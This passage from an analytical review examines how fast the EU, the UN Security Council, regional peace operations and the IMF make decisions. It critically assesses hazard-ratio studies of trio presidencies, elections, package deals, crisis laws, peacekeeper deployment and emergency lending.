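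The second analysis, a Cox model of individual proposals, looks much stronger. Proposals made since 2007 were 51 percent more likely to reach agreement at any given moment, or 38 percent in the version with the most control variables. A hazard ratio of 1.38 means that when half the proposals would still be pending without the joint agenda, 38 percent would be pending with it. The effect also appeared among consultation laws alone, which suggests that it was not just due to Parliament and the Council concluding more co-decision laws at first reading in these years, a shortcut that consultation laws do not have.

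However, the variable for the joint agenda is 0 for proposals made before 2007 and 1 for all later ones. It doesn't record whether a law was on a trio's agenda, so it also captures any other lasting change from around that time. In the same model, the chance of agreement falls by almost half after the enlargement of May 2004. Together, the two estimates put the chance after 2007 about a quarter lower than before the enlargement. The apparent benefit of the trios could therefore be a partial recovery as the ten new members learned how the Council works. Toshkov, by contrast, found no overall slowdown after 2004. The time series, though the weaker of the two results, showed no trend before 2007, which is some evidence against a gradual recovery.

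Van Gruisen's other estimates for the presidency are useful because they test the reasoning behind the reform.

| Feature | Expected effect | Hazard ratio in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| joint 18-month agenda | faster | 1.38 |
| one of the five largest countries in the chair | faster | 1.21 |
| each earlier turn in the chair | faster | 0.98 |
| greater left–right distance between successive presidencies | slower | 1.02 |
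| proposal from the last three months of a trio | slower | 0.90 (not significant) |

Laws took slightly less time when a presidency was ideologically far from its successor, although this estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. They should have taken longer if changes of priority between presidencies were a major cause of delay. Laws also took longer under countries that had held the presidency more often, contrary to what one would expect. A large country with ten earlier presidencies would have no speed advantage over a small country holding its first, because the factor of 0.98 for each earlier presidency compounds to 0.82, which cancels the factor of 1.21 for being large.

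Van Gruisen also concluded that the trios had neutralized political conflict by settling disputes in advance among three dissimilar governments. A greater left–right distance between the governments whose votes were decisive reduced the chance of agreement before 2007, but made practically no difference afterwards. However, this measure has the same value for every proposal under the same voting rule in a given half-year, so it does not measure the dispute over any particular law. Van Gruisen found no effect when measuring the distance between governments by their views on European integration or their contributions to the EU budget.

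Kirpsza reports that Klüver and Sagarzazu also found that decisions come faster toward the end of a presidency. This fits the idea that deadlines make negotiators impatient, here because the chair wants to show results before handing over. But presidencies always end in June and December, just before the summer and Christmas breaks, so officials might be finishing pending work before a holiday, whoever holds the chair. Controlling for the month can't separate the two effects, because it would remove both.

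### Urgency, elections and package deals

Kirpsza's own study examines what makes negotiators settle, using 599 controversial laws that the Commission proposed and the EU enacted under co-decision between 1999 and 2009. Many of the larger samples are dominated by routine business, a problem this study avoids by concentrating on contested laws. Laws passed faster if they were urgent or if the negotiations took place before a European election. They took longer if the main negotiators, the Council presidency and the rapporteur (the member of Parliament in charge of the law), were ideologically far apart.

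The result for urgency is what bargaining theory predicts, but urgent proposals also differ from others in ways that may speed them up. Governments tend to agree that something must be done, and the Commission may leave out anything that could hold up the talks. An extension of an expiring law, for example, can contain almost nothing new. Declaring a contested reform urgent would give it a deadline but none of these other advantages, so it would probably save less time than Kirpsza's comparison of urgent and other proposals suggests.

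The election result has a different weakness, because the sample contains only enacted laws and so includes proposals from its last years only if they passed quickly. Some of the speed before the June 2009 election may therefore come from how the sample was selected. This problem is smaller for the 2004 election because the data continue for another five years.

The rush to finish old files before the 2024 election is independent evidence that Parliament and the Council hurry before elections. Because those files were old, finishing them also raised the average duration for the whole term. An approaching election can therefore make a pending law more likely to pass and also raise the average age of the laws that pass. Kirpsza's finding concerns the first effect, while the EU's official averages reflect both.

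National elections seem to have the opposite effect. Kleine's *Negotiating under political uncertainty* analyzed more than 14,000 proposals from 1976 to 2006 and found that agreement was less likely while a national election was pending. The two findings are compatible because the elections create different incentives. A European election threatens to interrupt Parliament's work on every open file, so its negotiators lose by waiting. Before a national election, the other governments don't know whom they will soon be dealing with, and may do better to wait. Kleine expected this effect to be larger for elections in large countries, whose agreement is usually harder to do without.

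The distance between negotiators is also hard to measure, because a rapporteur normally faces several presidencies in turn, and more of them the longer a law takes. A study that uses the widest distance during the negotiations would find larger distances for slow laws simply because they span more presidencies. Using the first presidency avoids this, but may measure the distance to a government whose presidency ended long before the deal. Still, Klüver and Sagarzazu concluded more broadly that ideological agreement between the EU's institutions affects how fast it makes laws, and van Gruisen cites their work among several studies in which conflict slowed decisions.

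Kirpsza found that package deals were associated with faster adoption when the trades were within a single law and with slower adoption when they linked several laws. In a single-law trade, one side might give way on the scope of a rule and the other on its starting date. The finding helps with a puzzle in bargaining theory, where Häge had objected that there was no obvious reason for a package to take longer than a simple deal.

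One reason is that a package has to wait for its slowest part. If three laws each have an independent 50 percent chance of being ready within 18 months, the chance that all three are ready by then is only 12.5 percent. A trade within one law doesn't have this problem, because there is only one text to finish.

Another reason is selection. Kardasheva's *Package Deals In EU Decision Making* examined 1,465 co-decision and consultation proposals that the EU completed between May 1999 and April 2007. In her account, governments use packages to keep control over spending and get laws adopted without delay, and Parliament gains powers in return. If governments use packages for laws that would otherwise get stuck, linked laws will be slower than average even if the packages sped them up. Kirpsza's comparison can't show how long the same laws would have taken on their own, so it isn't evidence against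 using packages to break a deadlock.

### Early agreements

When Parliament and Council settle a law in trilogues during the first reading, they do more of the work before the first formal vote. Toshkov and Rasmussen found in 2012 that an early agreement makes the first reading longer. An early agreement can still save time overall by avoiding a second reading. For example, if the first reading takes 16 months with an early agreement and 12 months without one, but the second reading would take another ten months, the early agreement saves six months.

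It is hard to estimate how much time early agreements actually save, because the laws that go to a second reading tend to be contested or interrupted. Early agreements have also become so common that few ordinary laws are left to compare them with.

Van Gruisen and Häge both measured time only up to the Council's first agreement. Early agreements lengthen the first reading, so their spread makes the Council look slower in such data, even if the complete procedure gets faster. This makes van Gruisen's finding of a speed-up after 2007 more credible, since the trend toward early agreements should have worked against it. It also means that part of the delay Häge found when farm laws moved to co-decision may have replaced time that a second reading would otherwise have taken.

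Trilogues take place behind closed doors. The evidence doesn't clearly show that this saves time, though it should if Häge is right that public scrutiny slows ministers down. Lei reports that Brandsma and Meijer (2020) found no effect of transparency on how long decisions took. In their study, the duration depended on how politically complex the issue was.

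## Crisis laws and pressure from national leaders

In bargaining theory, negotiators concede sooner when delay hurts them more. Delay hurts many governments at once in a crisis, so crisis laws should pass unusually fast. National leaders might speed them up further by calling for quick action at a summit. Lei's 2023 overview of what affects the EU's speed doesn't list crises. Bressanelli and colleagues tested both ideas on their 2,139 co-decision laws and pending proposals from 1999 to 2024, and also interviewed 20 officials, advisers and politicians. Crisis laws did pass faster, but the leaders' calls don't seem to be the reason.

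### Identifying crisis laws and leaders' priorities

The Commission attaches a memorandum to each proposal to explain its purpose. Two coders read these memoranda and marked a proposal as a crisis law if the Commission presented it as a response to one of seven crises: the financial and eurozone crisis, the migration crisis, Covid-19, climate change, Brexit, the energy supply crisis and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A passing reference, such as a remark that investment had fallen since the financial crisis, did not count.

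The Commission writes the memorandum before negotiations start, so a law's later speed can't influence its label. But the category is very broad. A climate law that changes whole industries counts the same as a Covid law that extended the deadlines for citizens' initiatives.

A proposal counted as a leaders' priority if the European Council mentioned it in its conclusions, the written statement after a summit. It kept that status for 12 months after each mention, because leaders tend to return to the same themes at summits a year later. A law on coordinating national social security systems appeared in five sets of conclusions and so counted as a priority for 35 of its 57 months. Leaders prioritized 305 of the 2,139 proposals at least once.

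### How much faster crisis laws pass

In the model with control variables, a pending crisis law was 1.78 times as likely to pass in any month as a comparable non-crisis law. The standard error implies a range of about 1.5 to 2.1. If that ratio held throughout, 29 percent of crisis proposals would still be pending when half of the comparable non-crisis proposals were.

However, the ratio is much higher in the first months. Bressanelli and colleagues also ran the model on shorter periods, each starting with the Commission's proposal, and ran it separately for the years before and after the Lisbon Treaty.

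| Time since the proposal | Crisis law, before Lisbon | Crisis law, after Lisbon | Leaders' priority, before Lisbon | Leaders' priority, after Lisbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first 8 months | 3.55 | 5.17 | 4.44 | 1.72 |
| first year | 2.30 | 3.49 | 1.63 | 1.60 |
| first 18 months | 2.35 | 2.52 | 1.28 | 1.57 |
| no limit | 1.50 | 1.92 | 0.89 | 1.49 |

Because few laws pass within eight months, the hazard ratio of 5.17 can still leave most crisis proposals pending at that point. If 5 percent of ordinary proposals passed in that time, the ratio would imply that 23 percent of comparable crisis proposals did.

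As König argued about QMV, an effect can appear to fade when a model mixes different kinds of proposals. Suppose a third of crisis proposals are emergency measures with a 50 percent chance of passing each month, and the other two-thirds always have the same 4 percent chance as ordinary laws. In the first month, the average chance for crisis proposals is 19 percent, almost five times that of ordinary laws. After eight months, nearly all the emergency measures have passed, so the average chance for the remaining crisis proposals is close to that of ordinary laws.

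### Why 8.92 is not an average effect

One model gives a crisis ratio of 8.92, five times the estimate of 1.78. It lets the effect change over time by adding cubic splines, which are smooth curves made of joined pieces. The 8.92 is the ratio when all the curve's terms equal zero, normally at the very start of the process, when hardly any law can pass.

The ratio for any later month also depends on how the ratio changes over time, as with Golub's time-varying estimate for QMV. For example, if the logarithm of the ratio fell by 0.1 a month, the ratio would be 2.7 after a year and about 1 after 22 months.

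In another version of the model, the crisis ratio is 1.70. This version uses data only up to March 2017, because the measure of the distance between Parliament and the Council ends there. The crisis effect didn't change detectably over time in these data, so a single ratio was enough. The data exclude the pandemic and the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which suggests that the emergency laws of 2020–22 account for much of the very high early ratio. But a change over time is also harder to detect in a smaller dataset, and even before Lisbon the crisis effect was larger in the first months.

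### The urgent procedure

Those emergency laws often went through Parliament's urgent procedure, which lets the full Parliament vote without waiting for a committee's report. According to *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*, the European Parliament's activity report for 2019–2024, Parliament used the procedure for 61 proposals in that term. Nearly all concerned Brexit, Covid-19 or the war in Ukraine, and 55 passed without a trilogue. They took 1.7 months on average, compared with 20 months for other laws that passed at first reading.

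The law to support ammunition production took only 78 days from proposal to signature, even though it needed trilogues. The Commission proposed it on 3 May 2023, and Parliament agreed to treat it as urgent six days later. Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 1 June, and the negotiators met on 6 and 11 July. Parliament approved the deal on 13 July, and Parliament and the Council signed the law a week later.

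Parliament uses the procedure for laws that are urgent and mostly uncontroversial, and many of these would have passed quickly anyway, so the gap between 1.7 and 20 months doesn't measure how much time the procedure saves. Two other laws in the table below passed quickly without it. A capital increase for the European Investment Fund took 37 days because the committee in charge skipped its usual detailed discussion, and a law on medicines for Northern Ireland took 107 days under the normal procedure.

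| Measure | Procedure | Proposed | Adopted or signed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas savings | Article 122 | 20 July 2022 | 5 August 2022 | 16 |
| Limits on energy companies' revenues | Article 122 | 14 September 2022 | 6 October 2022 | 22 |
| Capital for the European Investment Fund | co-decision, simplified | 16 November 2020 | 23 December 2020 | 37 |
| Defense loans (SAFE) | Article 122 | 19 March 2025 | 27 May 2025 | 69 |
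| Ammunition production | co-decision, urgent | 3 May 2023 | 20 July 2023 | 78 |
| Covid certificate | co-decision, urgent | 17 March 2021 | 14 June 2021 | 89 |
| Medicines for Northern Ireland | co-decision | 27 February 2023 | 14 June 2023 | 107 |
| Medical supplies in health emergencies | Article 122 | 16 September 2021 | 24 October 2022 | 403 |
| Six-Pack on economic governance | co-decision and consultation | 29 September 2010 | 8 November 2011 | 405 |
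| Two-Pack on economic governance | co-decision | 23 November 2011 | 21 May 2013 | 545 |
| Asylum and migration reform (2020 proposals) | co-decision | 23 September 2020 | 14 May 2024 | 1,329 |

The Six-Pack was a set of six laws that tightened the supervision of national budgets and economies during the eurozone crisis. *Improving urgency procedures and crisis preparedness within the European Parliament* (Maurer, 2022) lists two of them under the consultation procedure, so the co-decision data can include only four. Those four are dated 16 November 2011, eight days after the 405-day count ends.

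### Emergency measures without Parliament

Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Council adopt emergency economic measures on a proposal from the Commission, without Parliament's approval. The Council decides by qualified majority (Mańko, 2025, *Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU*), whereas the Maastricht Treaty required unanimity for most such measures. The Commission made 14 proposals under this article in the 2019–2024 term, compared with five in the preceding decade.

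Bressanelli and colleagues reasonably left these measures out because they studied only co-decision, but the measures include some of the EU's fastest crisis decisions. In July 2022, as Russia was cutting gas deliveries, the Commission proposed that member states reduce their gas use by 15 percent, and the Council adopted the measure 16 days later. Two months later, the Council took 22 days to agree to limit energy companies' windfall revenues.

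However, leaving Parliament out doesn't guarantee a fast decision. The framework for medical supplies took 403 days under Article 122, about as long as the Six-Pack. It prepared the EU for future health emergencies rather than responding to an ongoing one. It was also part of a package with a co-decision law on health threats, and Parliament's health committee used that law to propose amendments to the framework.

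Two defense laws allow a closer comparison. The ammunition law took 78 days with Parliament involved, and the much larger SAFE program, with €150 billion in loans, took 69 days without it. The laws differ too much to isolate the effect of Parliament's involvement, but they show that it does not have to add months when Parliament and the Council both want a quick result.

Article 122 also restricts what the Council can adopt quickly. The Council's lawyers hold that measures under it must be temporary. A study for Parliament took a more flexible view and pointed out that the Council had used the article for two permanent frameworks, including the one for medical supplies. Mańko notes that even these are designed for temporary situations. The choice of procedure can also lead to a court case. Verfassungsblog (2025) reported that Parliament decided in 2025 to challenge the use of Article 122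 for SAFE.

### Are crisis laws simply easier to pass?

Crisis laws might pass quickly because they require less of governments than other laws do. They may make smaller changes, expire soon, or reach the Council only when governments already nearly agree.

The statistical model provides some evidence that crisis laws are not less demanding than other laws. For laws that weren't a leaders' priority, the crisis ratio is only 1.29 without control variables. It rises to 1.78 when the model controls for the number of recitals, the type of law, media attention, the Commission's own priorities and whether the law expands the EU's powers. By these measures, crisis laws have features that usually slow a law down, yet they pass faster.

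But this result is an average across crisis laws, including long climate and banking laws. Crisis laws that pass quickly can still be narrow. The European Parliament describes the proposals it handled under the urgent procedure as targeted responses of limited scope, such as temporary measures. The number of recitals is also a poor measure of how much a law changes.

The model has no variable for whether a law expires. An expiry date should make agreement easier, because a government that dislikes a law gives up less if the law lasts only a year or two. The first Covid certificate law applied for 12 months, and the ammunition law for two years. In the table, every measure that took less than four months was temporary or narrow, and all those that took more than a year set lasting rules. These are selected examples, so they can't show how common the pattern is, but they are a strong reason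 not to expect permanent reforms to pass as quickly as emergency measures.

The Six-Pack and Two-Pack are better examples of how much a crisis can speed up a permanent and contested law. The Six-Pack was 37 percent faster than the overall average of 639 days, and the Two-Pack was 15 percent faster. Two packages are too few for an estimate, and they might have been unusual in other ways, since national leaders applied heavy pressure in both cases.

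The hardest possibility to rule out is that the Commission proposes crisis laws only when agreement is near. Parliament approved the law on medicines for Northern Ireland by 617 votes to 3, and the capital increase for the European Investment Fund by 652 to 30. The medicines law implemented part of a settlement with Britain, so the 107 days do not include the main political bargaining, which took place before the Commission made its proposal.

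The asylum reform is a clear counterexample. The Commission made its first proposals in 2016, after the migration crisis of the previous year. Everyone agreed that the situation was urgent, but governments disagreed sharply about who should take responsibility for refugees, and the main proposals stalled in the Council. The Commission presented new ones in 2020, and the Parliament and the Council adopted the package only in the spring of 2024, just before the European election.

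A more convincing test would use proposals that were already pending when a crisis began. The Commission couldn't have made those narrow or temporary in response to the crisis, or waited for agreement before presenting them. If they started to pass faster than similar proposals on unaffected subjects, the crisis would be the likely cause. Bressanelli and colleagues can't run this test with their data on crisis laws, because they label each proposal permanently according to why the Commission made it.

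### What a mention by the leaders adds

Summit conclusions aren't binding on Parliament or the Council. Bressanelli, Koop and colleagues (2025), in *The European Council*, classified the leaders' statements about laws. They found that 53 percent urge Parliament and the Council to decide, sometimes by a set date, and 22 percent only acknowledge or welcome work in progress. The rest ask for a new proposal or ask states to carry out an adopted law.

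With the control variables, a prioritized law was 1.23 times as likely to pass in a given month as a comparable law. Without them, the advantage disappears. Among laws unrelated to a crisis, prioritized ones were 27 percent less likely to pass in a given month before the Lisbon Treaty, and about as likely as others afterwards. This makes sense if leaders tend to pick difficult laws, and they did mention 27 percent of the laws that expanded the EU's powers, compared with 10 percent of other laws. But the estimated benefit then depends on how well the control variables measure that difficulty.

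Leaders might also mention laws that are about to pass anyway, which would make their influence look larger than it is. If so, the effect should be strongest right after a summit. But when Bressanelli and colleagues counted a mention for only six months, or only until the next summit, the effect became slightly weaker. This is some evidence against that explanation, and it is consistent with political pressure taking time to reach the officials who negotiate the text.

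The effect also depends on the age of the proposal. In the model with time-varying effects, a mention is associated with faster adoption early on, but the association starts to weaken after about 18 months. After about 30 months the ratio falls below 1, meaning that a mention is associated with slower adoption. Only 379 proposals, or 18 percent, were still pending by then, and the negative effect wasn't statistically significant when the researchers checked the later months separately.

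Some interviewees told Bressanelli and colleagues that the Commission may ask leaders to help with proposals that are stuck. A late mention may therefore be a sign of a serious dispute, so the result doesn't show that leaders delay old proposals by mentioning them. Still, it is evidence against the popular view that the European Council breaks deadlocks, at least for the average old proposal.

Bressanelli and colleagues conclude that leaders became more influential after the Lisbon Treaty gave the European Council a permanent president and more staff. The table of ratios supports this only in part. The effect lasted longer after Lisbon, but the ratio for the first eight months was higher before Lisbon (4.44, a very imprecise estimate) than after it (1.72). A direct test of whether leaders' priorities mattered more after Lisbon was significant only at the 10 percent level, in a model without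 the control variables.

The interviews suggest that ministers feel pressure because they lose standing at home if they can't reach a deal that the leaders have already endorsed. The Council's secretariat, which serves both leaders and ministers, also follows up on the conclusions after each summit. Leaders have no such authority over Parliament, but many of them head national parties that choose the candidates for European elections. The European party families also often meet before summits to coordinate.

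A mention by national leaders had no detectably different effect on crisis laws than on other laws. The estimated ratio of the two effects is 1.04, but given the standard error, the effect on crisis laws could be anywhere from 30 percent weaker to 55 percent stronger. The researchers suggest that leaders don't need to say a crisis law is urgent because everyone involved already knows it is.

Timing could also hide the leaders' influence. A law that passes in six or seven weeks may be finished before leaders can mention it at their next summit, so the fastest crisis laws often count as not prioritized. Leaders can also agree on a response before the Commission makes a proposal. This shortens the later talks, but the data don't count the law as a priority. Leaders discussed relations with Britain at several summits but never mentioned a Brexit law in their conclusions. Parliament handled 15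 Brexit laws under its urgent procedure in the 2019–2024 term.

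## Response times in the UN Security Council, peace operations and emergency lending

Researchers who study the United Nations (UN), regional peace operations and international lenders measure time from an event such as the outbreak of a war, a government's request for help or a vote to send troops. This lets them measure delays that the EU data leave out, such as time spent noticing a crisis or hoping it will pass.

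The time an organization takes to respond to a crisis has three parts: from the event until the organization formally discusses it (event to agenda), from that discussion until the organization decides to act (agenda to decision), and from the decision until the action begins (decision to action). *Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* (2025) proposes a similar division into recognizing a crisis, deciding on measures and implementing them.

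Most studies measure only part of the time between an event and an organization's action. *Civil Conflict and Agenda-Setting Speed in the United Nations Security Council* (Binder and Golub 2020) measures how long civil conflicts took to reach the Council's agenda. *Only as fast as its troop contributors* (Lundgren, Oksamytna and Coleman 2021) measures how long UN peacekeepers took to arrive after the Council had authorized a mission. *Keep Friends Close, but Colleagues Closer* (Hardt 2013) compares how long four regional organizations took to decide on peace operations and start them.

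| Response | Clock starts | Clock stops | Cases | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council discusses a civil war | fighting reaches 25 deaths in a year | first formal meeting about it | 276 episodes of conflict, 1990–2016 | just over 3 years, but most never got there |
| Regional organization starts a peace operation | UN resolution or host government's request | operation begins on the ground | 70 operations, 1991–2009 | 4 to 6 months |
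| UN peacekeepers arrive | Council authorizes the mission | each group of 100 troops arrives | 28 missions, 1991–2015 | 1 month to over a year, depending on the mission |

These times don't add up to a total for a typical crisis, because each study covers different crises.

### Sudan, step by step

Two of the studies cover the UN Mission in Sudan, so the intervals can be compared for one case. The conflict between northern and southern Sudan became a full-scale civil war in the mid-1980s, and Binder and Golub date the Council's first discussion of it to 2003. The Council authorized 9,250 troops in 2005. Lundgren and colleagues report the Egyptian contingent's arrival month by month.

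| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scale civil war | mid-1980s | – |
| Council puts the war on its agenda | 2003 | almost 20 years |
| Council authorizes the mission | 2005 | about 2 years |
| 9 Egyptian soldiers in Sudan | 3 months after authorization | 3 months |
| 173 Egyptian soldiers | 6 months after authorization | 3 months |
| 632 Egyptian soldiers | 7 months after authorization | 1 month |

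The longest interval by far was between the event and its appearance on the Council's agenda. Even counted from 1990, after the Cold War rivalry that had paralyzed the Council, it lasted about 13 years. But an earlier discussion might not have brought peacekeepers much sooner, because a peacekeeping mission normally needs a peace agreement, and the two sides signed theirs only in January 2005.

Recognition also took longest in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014. Busby, Grépin and Youde (2016), in *Ebola*, report that the World Health Organization (WHO) was officially notified of cases in Guinea in March but declared an international emergency only in early August. The UN's Ebola mission began about a month later, in September. Delays continued after it began, since the International Peace Institute's *Mission to Stop Ebola* (2017) found that the mission was too centralized at first and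 failed to involve affected communities early on.

Libya is a counterexample. In 2011 the Council met six days after the uprising there had turned into an armed conflict.

### Which civil wars reach the Security Council

A conflict goes on the Council's agenda when the members hold a formal meeting about it. Any nine of the 15 members can force a meeting, and the five permanent members have no veto at this stage. In July 2005, for example, the Council discussed Zimbabwe although China and Russia had voted against it.

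Just under 30 percent of the 276 episodes reached the agenda. Binder and Golub kept the others in their Cox model as censored cases, observed until the fighting subsided or, for wars still going on, until the start of 2017. Including these cases is a major strength, because a dataset built from the Council's meetings would omit most civil wars, including some that permanent members wanted to keep off the agenda. The average of just over three years is less informative and too low, because it counts wars still off the agenda when observation ended as if they had reached it that day.

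The interests of powerful members had large effects on the chance that a waiting conflict would reach the agenda.

| Feature of the conflict or the Council | Change in the chance of reaching the agenda |
|---|---|
| a permanent member borders the country | −80% |
| one permanent member is its ally | −63%, after the first six months |
| permanent members sell it more arms | −89% |
| 212 more civilian deaths in a year | +67% |
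| 256,000 more refugees | +37% to +58%, after a year |
| four or more elected members are its allies | +214% |
| an elected member borders the country | −40% |
| elected members differ more in their general views | −35% |

(For arms sales and differences in views, the figure is for an increase of one standard deviation.)

Some of these estimates are more reliable than others. The standard errors imply that a border with a permanent member reduces the chance by 61 to 90 percent. For arms sales the range is 2 to 99 percent, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, even though the estimate is 89 percent. The effect of a border with an elected member was not statistically significant in some versions of the model.

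Binder and Golub conclude that permanent members try to keep the UN out of their neighborhoods. The result held when they controlled for region, which matters because the border variable could partly stand for Asia, where China and Russia have many neighbors with civil wars. The number of civilian deaths also mattered, while the total number of battle deaths did not, so the Council seems to respond to attacks on civilians more than to the scale of the fighting.

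The result for differing views matches bargaining theory's prediction for the EU that decisions take longer when governments want different things. Among the permanent members, however, the effect disappeared within weeks or months in most versions of the model. The measure of differing views is also indirect, based on how governments vote in the UN General Assembly, because nobody has data on what each government wanted the Council to do about each war.

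*Selective attention*, a newer study covering 1989–2019, found that conflicts over which members have divergent interests are more likely to enter the Council's agenda. This appears to contradict Binder and Golub's result, but the difference may come from how divergence is measured. *Selective attention* considers members' interests in each conflict, while Binder and Golub use one value per year for all conflicts. A Council that is generally divided may take up fewer wars, and those it does take up may be the ones its members care enough about to disagree over.

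### Do friendly ambassadors decide faster?

The Council doesn't always act on items that reach its agenda. According to Binder and Golub, Allen and Yuen's 2017 work timed how quickly the Council acted on items already on the agenda, and the two researchers suspected that permanent members had kept off the agenda the matters closest to their own interests. If so, the remaining items are easier than average, and the Council looks faster than it would be if it discussed every crisis.

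Hardt's study of regional organizations measures the time from a Security Council resolution or the host government's formal request to the start of a peace operation. The African Union took 3.8 months on average, the Organization of American States 4.3, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) 4.5, and the EU 6.2. The EU was the slowest although it had more money than the others. If there were no real difference between the EU and the rest, a gap this large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time, so the evidence that the EU is slower is suggestive but not strong.

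To explain the gap, Hardt interviewed 50 ambassadors from the four organizations. About 91 percent said friendships with other ambassadors significantly affected their decisions, and 85 percent said their most important negotiations happened outside formal meetings. Friends can tell each other how far their governments are really willing to go, which should shorten the search for a compromise. The EU's ambassadors met formally about every other day, compared with twice a month at the African Union. Some of the EU's ambassadors said they wanted to spend their evenings with people other than their colleagues.

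The interviews make this mechanism plausible, but we can't tell from them how much time it saves. The ambassadors reported contact outside formal meetings 6.6 times a week at the African Union and 5.4 times at the EU. One extra conversation a week probably doesn't explain a difference of more than two months. Frequency is only a rough measure of trust, but with four organizations, almost any other difference could explain the ranking equally well. For example, the African Union's Peace and Security Council has only 15 members, so fewer governments have to agree. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, since the OSCE had 56 members and was also faster than the EU. The ambassadors also described their working relationships at the time of the interviews, while the operations go back to 1991.

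Prior agreement could also explain why some organizations decide faster. Ambassadors whose governments already agree may become friends more easily, and their organization would decide quickly even without those friendships. Hardt's strongest reply is that friendships did not follow political alliances. The ambassadors of two of the EU's three largest states disliked each other and rarely met informally, although their countries had very close relations. This makes it unlikely that friendships merely reflect alliances, but the African Union's members may still have agreed more about the missions they were asked to send.

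One of Hardt's cases shows how hard it is to separate the effect of friendship from that of concessions. Cyprus blocked Atalanta, the EU's anti-piracy mission, because it opposed cooperation with NATO, of which Turkey is a member. The Cypriot representative and a friend from an Eastern European state then worked out a compromise. The EU would use only its own equipment and limit cooperation with NATO to keeping lines of communication open, which gave Cyprus most of what it wanted. The friendship may have helped the two find this deal sooner, but the concession could have been enough to end the dispute.

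The comparison also depends on which operations the organizations took on. The Global Observatory's *New Book Suggests Rigid Norms Delay Crisis Response Times* (2014), a review of Hardt's *Time to React*, objects that the book doesn't control for the type of operation. Governments usually think longer about a large military force than about a few civilian advisers. The book covers 61 operations, and its averages for the African Union and the EU are nearly the same as those in the article.

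Hardt's data also leave out requests that never led to an operation. Suppose two organizations each receive five easy requests and five hard ones. Both send missions for the easy requests after three months each. The first ignores the hard requests, while the second sends missions for those too, after nine months each. The second organization's average is six months, so it looks half as fast as the first, even though it handled the easy requests just as quickly and also responded to the hard ones. Hardt's data can't show whether this happened, because nobody counted the unanswered requests.

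### From the vote to troops on the ground

The UN has no army, so after the Council authorizes a mission, UN officials have to find governments willing to send troops. Each government must then approve the deployment, usually sign an agreement with the UN, and assemble and equip its soldiers. Lundgren and colleagues therefore timed each country's deployment separately. The median deployment time was one month for a mission in Somalia and over a year for the one in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

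Money was one influence on how quickly governments deployed peacekeepers. The UN pays every government the same $1,428 per soldier per month, which is worth more to governments that spend little on their own soldiers. The payment came to about $17,100 a year, compared with the roughly $5,900 Pakistan spent per soldier and the $53,500 South Africa spent. Pakistan deployed its peacekeepers about twice as fast as South Africa. In the statistical model, spending one standard deviation less per soldier raised the chance that waiting troops would arrive in a given month by 20 percent.

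The researchers suggest that the UN use financial incentives to speed up deployment, but in their data most of the effect disappeared after 2000. The coefficient for spending per soldier shrank from −0.33 to about −0.09, perhaps because many of the countries that send troops had become richer. Raising the payments might restore the effect, but the results for the 1990s are a poor guide to how much it would help now.

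Other features of the contributing countries also mattered:

- **Refugees:** Troops were 65 percent more likely to arrive in a given month if their country had taken in refugees from the conflict.
- **Parliaments:** The chance was 26 percent lower where parliament had to approve the deployment, which raised the median time from four months to six.
- **Military strength:** Countries with larger defense budgets were faster only in the first months of a mission.

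The result for parliaments comes from a model that excludes 26 outlying observations. When they are included, the reduction is 18 percent and significant only at the 10 percent level. A comparison of Norway and Sweden, two similar countries, fits the larger estimate, though the difference between them could have other causes. Norway's government can send troops on its own authority and took four months on average, while Sweden's needs parliament's approval for most missions and took more than a year.

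The data leave out troops that governments promised but never sent, because such promises are confidential. They also leave out troops that arrived more than three years after the vote. Both omissions make the UN look faster. The researchers also excluded soldiers who were already in the country with another organization and only changed command. This makes the UN look slower, because these troops are available almost at once.

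Deployment has not become faster, despite repeated reforms. In the 2010s, waiting troops were about 63 percent less likely to arrive in a given month than in the 1990s (uncertainty range 7 to 85 percent). Coleman, Lundgren and Oksamytna (2020) attribute the slow progress partly to policy paradigms, the settled ways of thinking that governments and officials bring to reform talks. Some governments now promise to deploy units within 60 days of a request, but by the UN's count only eleven units have deployed under this arrangement.

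The wait for peacekeepers can be dangerous for civilians. In *Punching before the Bell Rings*, Kathman, Benson and Diehl (2023) found that before peacekeepers arrived, armed groups' violence against civilians rose with the number of Council resolutions on the conflict. Fighters may be trying to gain an advantage before the peacekeepers get there. However, the Council may pass more resolutions when it sees violence increasing, so the resolutions need not have caused the rise.

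### Emergency loans and World Bank projects

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that can't pay their foreign bills, and it can send money much faster than the UN can send troops. In *The Response Speed of the International Monetary Fund*, Mody and Saravia measured the time from the start of a financial crisis to the start of an IMF program. The IMF responded faster to more severe crises. Political links to the United States made a program more likely but sped it up mainly in major crises. The IMF didn't become reliably faster overall, though in the mid-1980s it began to respond more strongly to severe crises.

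This measure includes the time the government in crisis took to ask for help. Governments may put off asking because the IMF attaches unpopular conditions to its loans. Mody and Saravia found that democracies had previously tended to stall the start of programs, so the IMF was not responsible for all of the delay.

The IMF's final decision on a loan can be very quick. In December 1997, its Executive Board approved a loan to South Korea one day after the formal request. But a government normally files its request only after it has agreed on the conditions with IMF staff. Those talks can take a single two-week visit, or several visits over months or even years. The time from request to approval resembles the time the EU's Council takes to adopt a text already settled in trilogues.

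Powerful members can delay a loan as well as speed it up. In November 1982 the IMF told Mexico's creditor banks that it wouldn't approve a loan until they promised in writing to lend more. This protected the banks' home countries from a default but made the borrower wait. Across 275 loan requests from 1984 to 2012, borrowers that owed more to banks from the five leading economies waited longer for approval during much of the 1980s, but less time from the 1990s on. By then money could leave a country so quickly that the banks gained more from a fast rescue.

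Creditors can still delay an IMF loan to a country that is renegotiating its debts, because the IMF first needs assurances from the governments the country owes money to. IMF (2024) describes reforms to obtain these assurances faster and to let the IMF approve a program in principle while it waits for them.

Speed can leave little time for scrutiny. For exceptionally large loans, the IMF's Board holds an early informal meeting to discuss the risks. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Strengthened decision making procedures* found that directors received the staff's assessment an average of two and a half days before this meeting, and a day or less before in nearly half the cases. The directors therefore had difficulty consulting their governments.

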